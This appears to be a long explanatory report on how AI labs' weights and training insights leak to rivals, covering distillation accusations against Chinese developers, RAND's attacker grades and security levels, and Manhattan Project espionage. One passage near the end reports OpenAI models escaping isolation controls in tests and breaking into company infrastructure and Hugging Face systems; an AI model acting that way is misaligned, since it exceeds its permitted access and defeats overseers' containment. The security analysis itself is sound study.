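The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but the volume of data can't prove that. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens would have been less than a thousandth of the total. However, developers use far less data in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks, and good examples matter most in those stages. According to Caixin Global, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 for those stages of Kimi K3.

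None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, but the Chinese government did. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Beijing had already made a counter-accusation in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

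DeepSeek had denied an earlier version of the charge during peer review of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the underlying model had trained on web pages that may have contained text written by other companies' models. But in February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' answers, Just Security reports.

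The evidence on Kimi K3 is also disputed. After American officials accused Moonshot in July of stealing intellectual property, several researchers said they had seen no evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the accusation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale but offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot.

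American companies disagree, partly in line with their interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and pressed for the government's investigation. Nvidia sells chips across the industry, and in July it published a letter, which Meta and Microsoft also signed, asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised access to data. Meta then released an open-weight model and advertised that it had used distillation to train it.

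Unauthorised distillation probably happened on a large scale, since several developers and three agencies describe it, and developers can see the traffic in their own logs. However, logs of questions and answers are not enough to determine how much it improved the Chinese models.

### Telling the routes apart

Any of the routes could produce a lag of a few months, so we can't tell from the lag alone how a rival caught up. Comparing computing power is a partial check. Epoch's estimates imply that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores almost as high (148.2 against 150.0). From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. At that rate, Moonshot would have needed about 28 months to match GPT-5 with an eleventh of the computing,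 even if it had always known exactly what OpenAI knew.

On those assumptions, even complete knowledge of OpenAI's methods would not explain such a short lag. Moonshot may have saved computing by distilling, found better methods of its own or tuned its model to the benchmarks, and techniques may have improved faster since 2023. The calculation is rough because Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. But even if OpenAI used only four times as much computing as Moonshot, the expected delay would still be 16 months.

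Mythos is a better test of distillation because Anthropic never offered it to the public. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026 Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking. GLM-5.3 was already available in August. If the warning was right, Z.ai matched Mythos in hacking less than five months after Mythos was announced, which is about as long as rivals take to match a model that anyone can buy.

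This counts against the idea that rivals keep up mainly by distilling the model they are trying to match, but it doesn't rule out distillation from other models. Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from models including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI began selling in April. AISI found that GPT-5.5 had made a jump in hacking ability comparable to that of Mythos. Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind also suggests that it did not fully match Mythos.

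Better data could show how much know-how reaches rivals by each route. To measure what distillation adds, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with the distilled answers and one without, and compare them. Outside researchers could run a small version of this test with an open-weight model and a developer's permission. They could also track a rival's progress after a developer cuts off its access. If the rival's next models fall further behind than those of similar companies that never had access, distillation probably accounted for much of the rival's earlier progress.

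The most useful record of how an algorithmic insight spread would show when the front-runner first used the technique, when anyone first published it, when a rival hired someone who knew it and when the rival first used it. A rival that used the technique before anyone published it did not learn it from a paper. If the rival had also hired nobody from the front-runner, independent discovery or theft becomes more likely. Lawsuits over departing staff supply a few of these dates, but mostly for employees who took files.

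Shared mistakes would help to tell theft from independent discovery. Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps so they could tell when a competitor had copied the map instead of surveying the town. Two labs may well arrive at the same good method independently, but they are unlikely to make the same typing error in their code or choose the same arbitrary setting to six decimal places. This test works best for stolen code and data, because an idea that someone can explain in a sentence contains no such errors or arbitrary choices.

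The companies hold nearly all of these records. A leading company has little reason to publish when it first used a secret technique, and an accused rival has even less reason to publish its training data. Researchers can learn more about old techniques, once the secrets no longer matter commercially. For instance, DeepMind disclosed the date of Gopher's training a year later, in its paper on the model.

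## What security experts say about protection and its cost in speed

People who break into computer systems or protect them for a living can make an informed guess about how hard it would be for a determined attacker to steal a particular secret. Counting incidents and timing rivals can't show this. RAND has collected such expert guesses in two studies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out what it would take to protect the weights of frontier models. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to algorithmic insights.

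Both teams graded the possible attackers, because defences that stop a lone amateur may do nothing against an intelligence service. They listed the routes to the secret and asked experts which grades of attacker could use each one. They used the answers to work out what defences a company would need against each grade.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls the strength of an attack its operational capacity, or OC. It describes each grade by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

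| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
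| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

OC4 attackers have more money than OC3 attackers. A state's team can also intercept communications, act with legal cover, and combine hacking with physical operations and the recruitment of informants.

Attackers can spend these budgets on zero-days, software flaws that have no fix because neither the vendor nor the wider security community knows about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the type of system. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's budget. An OC3 group could not afford the most expensive, but an OC4 team could buy four of them. A buyer can often keep using a zero-day for a long time. An earlier RAND study found that outsiders made zero-days public an average of 6.9 years after an exploit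 developer found them.

RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A company can therefore face an OC4 operation, with a hundred professionals working for a year, without being a government's top priority. It only has to be among the hundred or so most interesting targets, and few are more interesting than the developer of the world's best AI model.

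Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang but can already open the files. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against such a gang, though some of the measures differ. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files with his ordinary employee access, would belong in OC3.

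The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the attacker grades. A company at SL3 should be able to stop OC3 attacks, and one at SL4 should be able to stop most OC4 attacks. RAND describes systems at the first four levels as "likely" to thwart the matching attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the attackers at its level.

### From weights to insights

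For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government security specialists, people from the wider security industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because a thief can use them at once. Besides computers, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network), and may be able to infer that from the file. Weights are also easier to protect than most other secrets. A frontier model's file is terabytes in size, so a company has a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy it. Many employees use the model but few need to read the weights themselves, so the company can put the file behind an interface that returns only the model's answers.

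If a company limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, a two-terabyte file takes almost two days to send out. A two-page description of a training method takes less than a thousandth of a second, or an engineer can memorize it. RAND therefore left architecture, code and training data out of its first study, though it acknowledged that they mattered too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to help test draft security levels. Ten experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten contributed separately. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants answered yes or no to whether attackers of each grade could use each route and whether the proposed defences would help. The researchers combined the answers, converted them to a five-point scale and compared the attackers' score with the defenders'. They considered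 a draft level too weak if the attackers scored much higher, and stricter than necessary if the defenders did.

The resulting catalogue has 44 routes, 38 of them from the study of weights. Five of the six new routes are former employees, drawing someone out in conversation, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. These were of little use for stealing weights, which run to terabytes, too much to read off a screen. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later reveals its developer's methods.

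The same insight can be in code, documents and people's memories, so a company that secures its code has blocked only one way of stealing it. RAND recommends keeping weights off laptops from SL2 upwards, but this rule would be impractical for insights because researchers need to read, discuss and change them all day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong connection between how much an insight is worth and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't rely on its most valuable insights being bulky enough to be hard to steal.

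### Why the experts worry most about people

The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. This includes bribing, blackmailing or seducing an employee, getting a spy hired, and having a friendly conversation with someone who doesn't realise they are giving anything away. Technical defences are weak here because the employee is allowed to know the secret. Encryption, for example, can't stop a researcher who has the key from reading a file and describing it to someone else.

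AI researchers may be more easily persuaded to reveal secrets than most people who hold valuable ones. Many come from a culture where people routinely explain their work and take a stranger's technical question as a compliment. Outsiders can ask such questions naturally at conferences, and remote work removes some informal checks, such as asking a colleague across the room whether they sent an odd email.

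The experts thought that even OC1 amateurs could carry out many attacks. These include exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and staff who fall for a trick, and tampering with the free software components on which most AI development depends. Such attacks work mainly because defenders are careless. RAND cites a figure that 57 per cent of employees write passwords on sticky notes.

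Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was 90 per cent sure in October 2026 that there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Someone could reach such a figure without suspecting any particular colleague. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and each independently has a one-in-2,000 chance of reporting to a foreign intelligence service. The chance that at least one of them does is about 92 per cent. If each employee's chance is one in 20,000, it falls to about 22 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on this rate, which outsiders don't know.

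If a large company has a fair chance of employing a spy, how much each employee can access matters a great deal. A foreign government would learn far more from the head of training research than from a cleaner or a recruiter. The experts therefore agreed strongly that compartmentalisation should be the basis for protecting insights. Under strict compartmentalisation, a spy working as a researcher would learn only some of them, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that detecting the spy would still be difficult.

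### Working life at each level

A researcher at a company with SL1 protection would notice very little of it. They would log in with a password and a second check, such as a code on their phone, and the company would encrypt their disk and watch the network for intruders.

At SL2, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The company keeps lists of who may see what, forbids staff to send insights over insecure channels and follows a set procedure when people leave. It also controls the use of its own insights as training data, since a model trained on them might reveal them to a customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most of these measures add little burden and that many frontier developers may already have them in place.

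SL3 turns the informal habits into formal rules. The company labels documents by sensitivity, gives each compartment a codeword and has staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Researchers must clear their desks and can't use their own laptops or plug in memory sticks. The company also restricts copying text and taking screenshots. Software tracks each person's usual behaviour and alerts the security team when someone departs from it, for example by opening files from a project they don't work on. SL3 is inconvenient, but defence contractors and other regulated businesses already operate much like this.

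SL4 would change how people work at an AI company. No one can access the most sensitive insights alone. Secure areas have no wireless internet, and staff leave their own devices outside and go through screening on the way out. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. The company reviews what employees publish and post on social media, sets strict rules for foreign travel and expects them to report certain relationships. Employees must take holidays and rotate duties, because a fraud or theft that needs constant attention may be discovered while the person responsible is away. The company also plants false information, giving different people slightly different versions so that it can trace a leaked copy to the leaker.

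The buildings also get shielding to block radio signals, soundproofing for sensitive rooms, and noise at the windows to make it harder to pick up speech from the vibration of the glass. Prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer recorded conversations in a conference room through September 2026. Monitoring for stray radio signals and unapproved connected devices might expose some hidden recorders, but RAND's benchmark includes it only from SL4 up.

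One SL4 measure would be especially disruptive for AI companies because it would stop them from using AI coding assistants that run outside the secure environment. Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily for coding and generating data, according to the company's *Risk Report* of February 2026. Anthropic could run Claude inside the secure network, but an assistant that can read all the code might reveal one compartment's work to someone in another. To prevent this, the company would need either separate copies of Claude with separate permissions or a very reliable filter.

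At SL5, the most sensitive work takes place in hardened buildings, on networks with no connection to the outside world. Nobody does this work from home, staff need a government security clearance or equivalent, and the company restricts their travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include on-site living quarters. The company buys equipment for different compartments from separate suppliers, so that a state that has tampered with one supply chain doesn't gain access to every compartment. Staff follow the rules even during an outage that an exception would fix.

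At SL5, no one may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This rule fits poorly with AI research, where people often make progress by combining what they know about several parts of a system. Someone trying to improve a model's reasoning, for instance, may need to know what was in its training data, how the training rewarded it and where it failed its tests. If these are in three separate compartments, nobody sees the whole problem, but if the company draws compartments widely enough to avoid this, each one holds a great deal of information. The secret weapons programmes of the Second World War faced the same choice.

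### The price in speed

The experts disagreed most sharply about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that strict security would have major drawbacks and that strong attackers made it necessary. They disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks in a particular organisation. That depends on how valuable the organisation's insights are, which a panel of security specialists has no special knowledge of.

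Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that physical protections such as soundproofing and shielded buildings were necessary or worth the money, whereas those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence veterans may know of attacks they can't discuss, or they may be recommending what they are used to, and outsiders have little way of telling which.

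Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden of security as minimal at SL1 and SL2, noticeable at SL3 and likely to transform the organisation at SL4 and SL5. They don't estimate how much slower research would become, and nobody at the workshop is on record with a figure. For a company in a race, the most important thing to know about a security plan is whether it would reduce the company's speed by 5 per cent or by 50.

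Even a modest slowdown would add up. From 2012 to 2023, better techniques each year tripled what developers could get out of a given amount of computing. If that pace continued and security slowed one company's progress in technique by a fifth, the company's yearly gain would be a factor of about 2.4 instead of 3. After one year it would need about 25 per cent more computing than an otherwise equal rival to build an equally good model, and after two years about 55 per cent more. A rich company might buy the extra chips. The one-fifth figure is only an assumption, and the calculation overstates the damage if the company can still learn from published papers, which SL5 wouldn't prevent.

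A company could replace the assumption with a measurement by moving one team to SL4 rules for six months, leaving a similar team as it was, and comparing how many experiments each completed and how useful the results were. This would be much better than a guess, though it would miss some losses, such as researchers who resign or never apply because they don't want to need their employer's approval for their holidays.

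Preparing for SL5 also takes time. RAND's researchers don't estimate how many years a company would need to reach it, but they identify the slowest parts. Building isolated facilities and having them accredited can take years and may need the government's cooperation. The company must also arrange clearances for staff, set up separate suppliers and reorganise its research so that nobody needs to work across the top compartments. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 eight months after GPT-5. At that pace, a company that waited until it had a model worth protecting at SL5 would release several more before its facilities were ready. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise companies that might need SL4 or SL5 to start the slow parts early, even if they never finish them.

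Romeo Dean attempted a more quantitative forecast for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of the near future published in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading American company has roughly SL2 protection in early 2026 and is working towards SL3, but is still far from being able to defend against states. Chinese agents steal the weights of its best model in early 2027. AI 2027 is based on extrapolated trends, war games and comments from experts. Its dates are predictions of what companies will do, not estimates of how fast a company could reach SL5 if it put security first.

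### How OpenAI and Anthropic rate

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its summary in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026).

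On RAND's scale, a company just below SL3 can't reliably stop ten professionals with a million dollars and a few months, let alone a state. If the ratings are right, by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly reached the level that the fictional company in AI 2027 is working towards early that year.

The ratings are for weights, and insights are probably no safer. Each of RAND's levels for insights requires everything in the corresponding level for weights, plus further measures. A company that falls short of SL3 for weights therefore also falls short of it for insights, where its level could easily be lower. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably choose SL4 for weights and only SL2 for insights if it believed attackers were mainly after the weights.

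Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described, and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, because many of the measures that separate SL2 from SL3, such as software that detects unusual behaviour by staff, can't be seen from outside. An outside assessor could rate a company too low by missing defences it doesn't disclose, or too high by assuming that its written policies work in practice.

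But Anthropic's own account is similar. According to Faisal, the company wrote in its August risk report that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It classed sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-day flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

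As the unnamed sources said, Anthropic is below SL4, because it leaves out the state attackers. It may also fall short of SL3, because it leaves out sophisticated insiders, and RAND counts insiders, including senior members of the research team, among the attackers that SL3 should stop. How likely that is depends on what Anthropic means by "sophisticated". Anthropic and its critics seem to agree on the main point, that a capable state could probably steal the company's weights if it tried hard enough.

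Most of the measures Rosen recommends are in the upper half of RAND's scale. She wants the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains and let fewer employees see sensitive information. According to Mehta, she also wants the government to give them specialised help and classified assessments of the threats they face. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require them to.

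OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also proposes that governments require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A rule that applied to every American developer would have an advantage over voluntary measures, because a company that tightened its security would not fall behind its domestic rivals, though it could still fall behind Chinese ones.

### How far to trust the experts

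Security experts seldom find out whether their judgments about protecting model weights were right, because a successful theft could stay secret for years. They do know a great deal about attacks on banks, government departments and ordinary software companies. RAND's 2024 team generally included an attack route only if it could find a case of someone using it against a real system. It also accepted some routes because several experts said that secret examples existed, which readers have to take on trust.

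The published scores are rounded averages, and they look more exact than they are. In the 2024 study, most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and after the first round they saw the team's provisional scores before giving their own views. RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. This is an efficient way to catch errors, but people tend to be drawn towards a number they have already seen.

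The yes-or-no answers in the later study also leave out how hard each expert thinks an attack would be. If all twenty experts think an OC3 group could just about manage an attack, the route gets a high score. If ten think the attack would be easy and ten think it impossible, the route gets a middling score. The scores can make the first attack look more feasible, while hiding that the experts agree it would be difficult and disagree deeply about the second.

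The choice of experts also matters. RAND lists one of the twenty in the 2026 study as an expert in AI research, one as an expert in AI safety, and nearly all the others as security specialists of some kind. They were well qualified to judge whether a spy could get into a building, but less able to judge what would happen to a research team whose members couldn't talk to each other, which may be one reason the study contains so little about lost speed. The 2024 study included many senior staff from AI companies, who knew the work first-hand but whose employers would have to pay for whatever RAND recommended.

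No one has experience of an AI company at SL5 either. RAND can point to classified government facilities as a model, but strict rules don't guarantee success even there. On the day of the report about the AI companies, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. They allegedly used an AI-powered hacking tool called Artex, according to The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not verify that report either. If it is correct, companies should be cautious about assuming that government help would make their secrets safe.

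AI is also changing what a small team can do. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. RAND grades attacks by capability, so it could still rate three people with a strong AI model as equal to ten without one. But the prices and headcounts in its definitions date from 2024. If AI makes each hacker several times as productive, many more groups can mount an OC3 attack, and a company has to improve its defences just to keep the same rating.

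Models can also behave like insiders. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models. The workshop participants discussed the possibility of a model stealing secrets, but they met in May 2025, when models were much worse at hacking.

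The experts' judgements deserve the most weight where people from different backgrounds agreed. They largely agreed on the basic measures at SL1 and SL2, the importance of employees and the high cost of the top levels. The exact boundary between SL3 and SL4 is much less certain, as is any claim that a given set of measures would stop a given state.

Companies could test some of these judgements directly. A developer could hire ten professionals, give them a million dollars and several months, and see whether they could copy a dummy file as large as its weights or learn the details of an invented training method. If they succeeded, the company could hardly claim to have reached SL3. If they failed, that would be weaker evidence that it had, since another ten might be better or luckier. An equally realistic test of SL5 would need a thousand people and up to a billion dollars, which only a few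 governments could manage.

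## What secret state and industrial programmes show

The Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, was close to a full test of SL5. The American army ran it from 1942 to 1945, while Soviet intelligence tried to learn all it could about the work. The army could open letters, place undercover agents in laboratories and draft suspects into uniform. Historians have since read decoded Soviet cables and notes from Soviet archives, so they know far more about this contest than anyone knows about attacks on AI companies.

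### How Groves divided the work

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, allowed people secret information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. The army divided up factory blueprints so that no recipient could tell what the whole plant was for. It had suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and it split orders for raw materials among several firms. Workers at one uranium plant got a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

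Laboratories exchanged results under written agreements. One from June 1943 covered Chicago, where physicists were working out how to make plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico, where others were designing the bomb. The two laboratories could exchange only information that would help both, and only through named people. They could not exchange anything about production reactors, weapons or schedules. On the most sensitive matters, either the director of Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer, or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

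Groves also kept the project from most of Congress, even though Congress was paying for it. The vice-president, Harry Truman, learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Stalin reportedly knew of the project long before then (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

### Free discussion inside the fence

Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos differently, insisting on weekly meetings where scientists could discuss problems from across the laboratory. The Nuclear Museum describes this exception as contained "inside the fence". In a 1965 interview on the museum's website, the physicist John Manley guessed that about 400 people attended. The laboratory stood on a remote mesa, censors read the mail, and nobody could travel to another site without Groves's permission. Ideas could therefore spread quickly within Los Alamos but could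 not easily leave it.

In effect, Groves let Oppenheimer put everyone who needed to combine ideas into one large compartment at Los Alamos. An AI company could do the same instead of following RAND's SL5 rule that nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. But a spy in a large compartment can learn a great deal. The two most important Soviet spies on the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, were both physicists at Los Alamos.

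Stricter rules might not have made much difference in Fuchs's case. He worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb, so he would have needed to understand its design under any system. Compartments can only limit what a spy learns about other people's work.

### What the participants said it cost

The physicist Leo Szilard made the most specific complaint. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that can explode. In 1940, at Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying how uranium atoms split, and Harold Urey was working on separating the two forms. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), Szilard wrote that officials stopped such groups from exchanging views freely from the autumn of 1940. As a result, he and Fermi didn't realise that a bomb of pure uranium-235 could be small and light, although they had made the relevant measurements.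 Physicists in Britain, who could discuss both subjects, did realise it, and the British government told the Americans in mid-1941.

After the war Szilard told a congressional committee that without compartmentalisation "We could have had it eighteen months earlier." But according to the dates in his own memo, the restrictions had hidden the idea for less than a year when the British news arrived. The restrictions also came two years before Groves took charge. Szilard blamed officials for other delays, including four months lost on an unsuitable contractor and five on moving an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee, but those delays came mainly from bad decisions by people who had not listened to the scientists. He was also hardly a neutral witness, since Groves disliked him from the start and he spent much of the war as "something of a pariah", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*.

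Even if eighteen months is too high, the complaint shows a serious weakness of compartments. A manager can make an exception when a researcher asks for a particular fact. But neither Columbia group knew that the other had the missing half of an important idea, so neither had a reason to ask.

Compartmentalisation also created a danger at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where huge plants separated uranium-235. The staff did not know that uranium-235 dissolved in water can start a reaction that kills people nearby, even in far smaller amounts than a bomb needs. Water slows neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting them. The army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and concluded that the plants were safe because they would never hold that much purified material. Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that the danger was discovered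 only because the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos to sort out some faulty measurements. Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution about and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium in the same way.

Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Richard Feynman to explain them. An officer told him to give the staff the rules without the physics. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules reliably without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were told the physics. The colonel in charge agreed.

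Feynman liked stories that made him look clever, so this one needs checking. *Feynman and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2014) summarises the historian Peter Galison's study of Feynman's wartime papers, which confirms that the danger was real. At 50 per cent enrichment, just 350 grams of uranium in water could be dangerous unless a neutron absorber such as cadmium was present. The papers also show that Feynman advised Oak Ridge for more than a year, which suggests that the problem took much more than one visit to fix.

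Other scientists had broader objections. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying the security policy meant doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck conceded after the war that the army had been right to be strict, but said its strictness had wasted talent and time.

Groves later claimed that compartmentalisation had made the project more efficient because people had to "stick to their knitting". But in February 1946 he told senators that it perhaps reduced some scientists' ability to do their best work, according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter for officials who decide what the US Department of Energy keeps secret. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) notes that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical parts of the project. Both of his statements could be true, because most of the money and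 labour went into building and running factories, where workers can do a good job without knowing what the product is for. An AI company depends on research for much more of its progress, so the same rules would probably slow it down more.

Nobody measured how much secrecy delayed the Manhattan Project overall, and there was no open version of the project to compare it with. It still went from Groves's appointment to a working bomb in less than three years, so strict secrecy is compatible with fast work, but few companies could match its budget or its hold on the world's best physicists. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* also cites an estimate that security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project.

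### What Soviet spies obtained

Los Alamos developed two kinds of bomb. The simpler one fired one piece of uranium-235 into another, so that together they were large enough to explode. The other used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, a method called implosion. The implosion bomb was much harder to design, but plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium, was easier to produce than uranium-235.

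Ord (2022) calls Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project a dramatic success. Two separate spies gave the Soviet Union the implosion design. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material in all. They also supplied plans of an Oak Ridge plant, data on separating uranium, a tiny sample of uranium-235 and part of a bomb's triggering mechanism. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies, but several of them held important posts.

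Army and FBI investigators found Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project's laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago during the war. At Los Alamos they listened to telephone calls and read letters but caught no spies, as Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015). British and American intelligence identified Klaus Fuchs only in 1949, from decoded cables. Historians publicly identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019, about 75 years after he began passing information.

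Part of the explanation is that Groves, as he said after the war, was mainly trying to prevent careless talk. The FBI and army intelligence, which shared responsibility for finding spies, also disliked each other. Most importantly, Groves would not turn away people he needed. He considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project", so he had him cleared despite Oppenheimer's past communist connections. AI companies face a similar choice when a foreign government may be putting pressure on someone with rare skills.

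### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which would mean that spying saved it two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, says it is an open question whether spying saved any time at all.

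Gordin and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* differ partly over how much work it takes to check stolen data. Soviet leaders feared that the FBI had planted false information, and the scientists had reason to think they would be executed if the first bomb test failed, so they repeated many of the measurements and calculations. Gordin argues that this may have taken as long as doing the work from scratch. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reasonably replies that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one.

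Even Gordin agrees that the spies greatly reduced the Soviets' uncertainty. Suppose a team has three equally promising designs, of which only one works, and each takes a year to build and test. Without help, the team needs two years on average and three at worst. A team that has stolen the right answer needs one year, even if it distrusts the answer and tests that design as thoroughly as it would any other.

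How much time the stolen design saved also depends on what was delaying the project. The Soviet Union had the design in 1945 but did not start its first plutonium-producing reactor until June 1948. If Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb while the engineers were building the reactor, stealing the design saved little or no time. Stolen information about reactors and plutonium would have been more useful, because it could speed up the slowest part of the work. In 1951 the Soviets tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which fits Holloway's estimate, though its designers had already studied the American one.

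Uranium supply complicates the estimate further. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore. Separating enough uranium-235 for the simple kind of bomb from the Soviets' poorer ore would have been slow and expensive, but they could use that ore to make plutonium, so the stolen plutonium design helped them get around the shortage. The shortage was also less severe than some Americans believed. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a summary of Gordin's book, says that 40 per cent of the world's known reserves were in the Soviet Union and that the Soviets made good use of German uranium.

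American forecasts from the time are a rough check on Holloway's guess of when the Soviets would have had a bomb without spies, because most of the forecasters knew little about the spying. In 1946 a group of physicists expected a Soviet bomb in about 1951, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. That October an intelligence estimate, quoted in a CIA history, gave a range of 1950 to 1953. Both forecasts match Holloway's guess. But Arthur Compton, who had run the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Many forecasters underrated Soviet engineers, so spying was not the only reason the Soviets beat their predictions.

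A saving of about two years therefore seems plausible, but it is an informed guess. Even a shorter one could have mattered. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950. On one reading, he agreed partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the Americans.

### Technical details or the general outline

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, supported publication because he expected thousands of former employees to talk and wanted a clear line between what they could and could not say. Officials also thought the Soviets could easily find out most of what was in the report.

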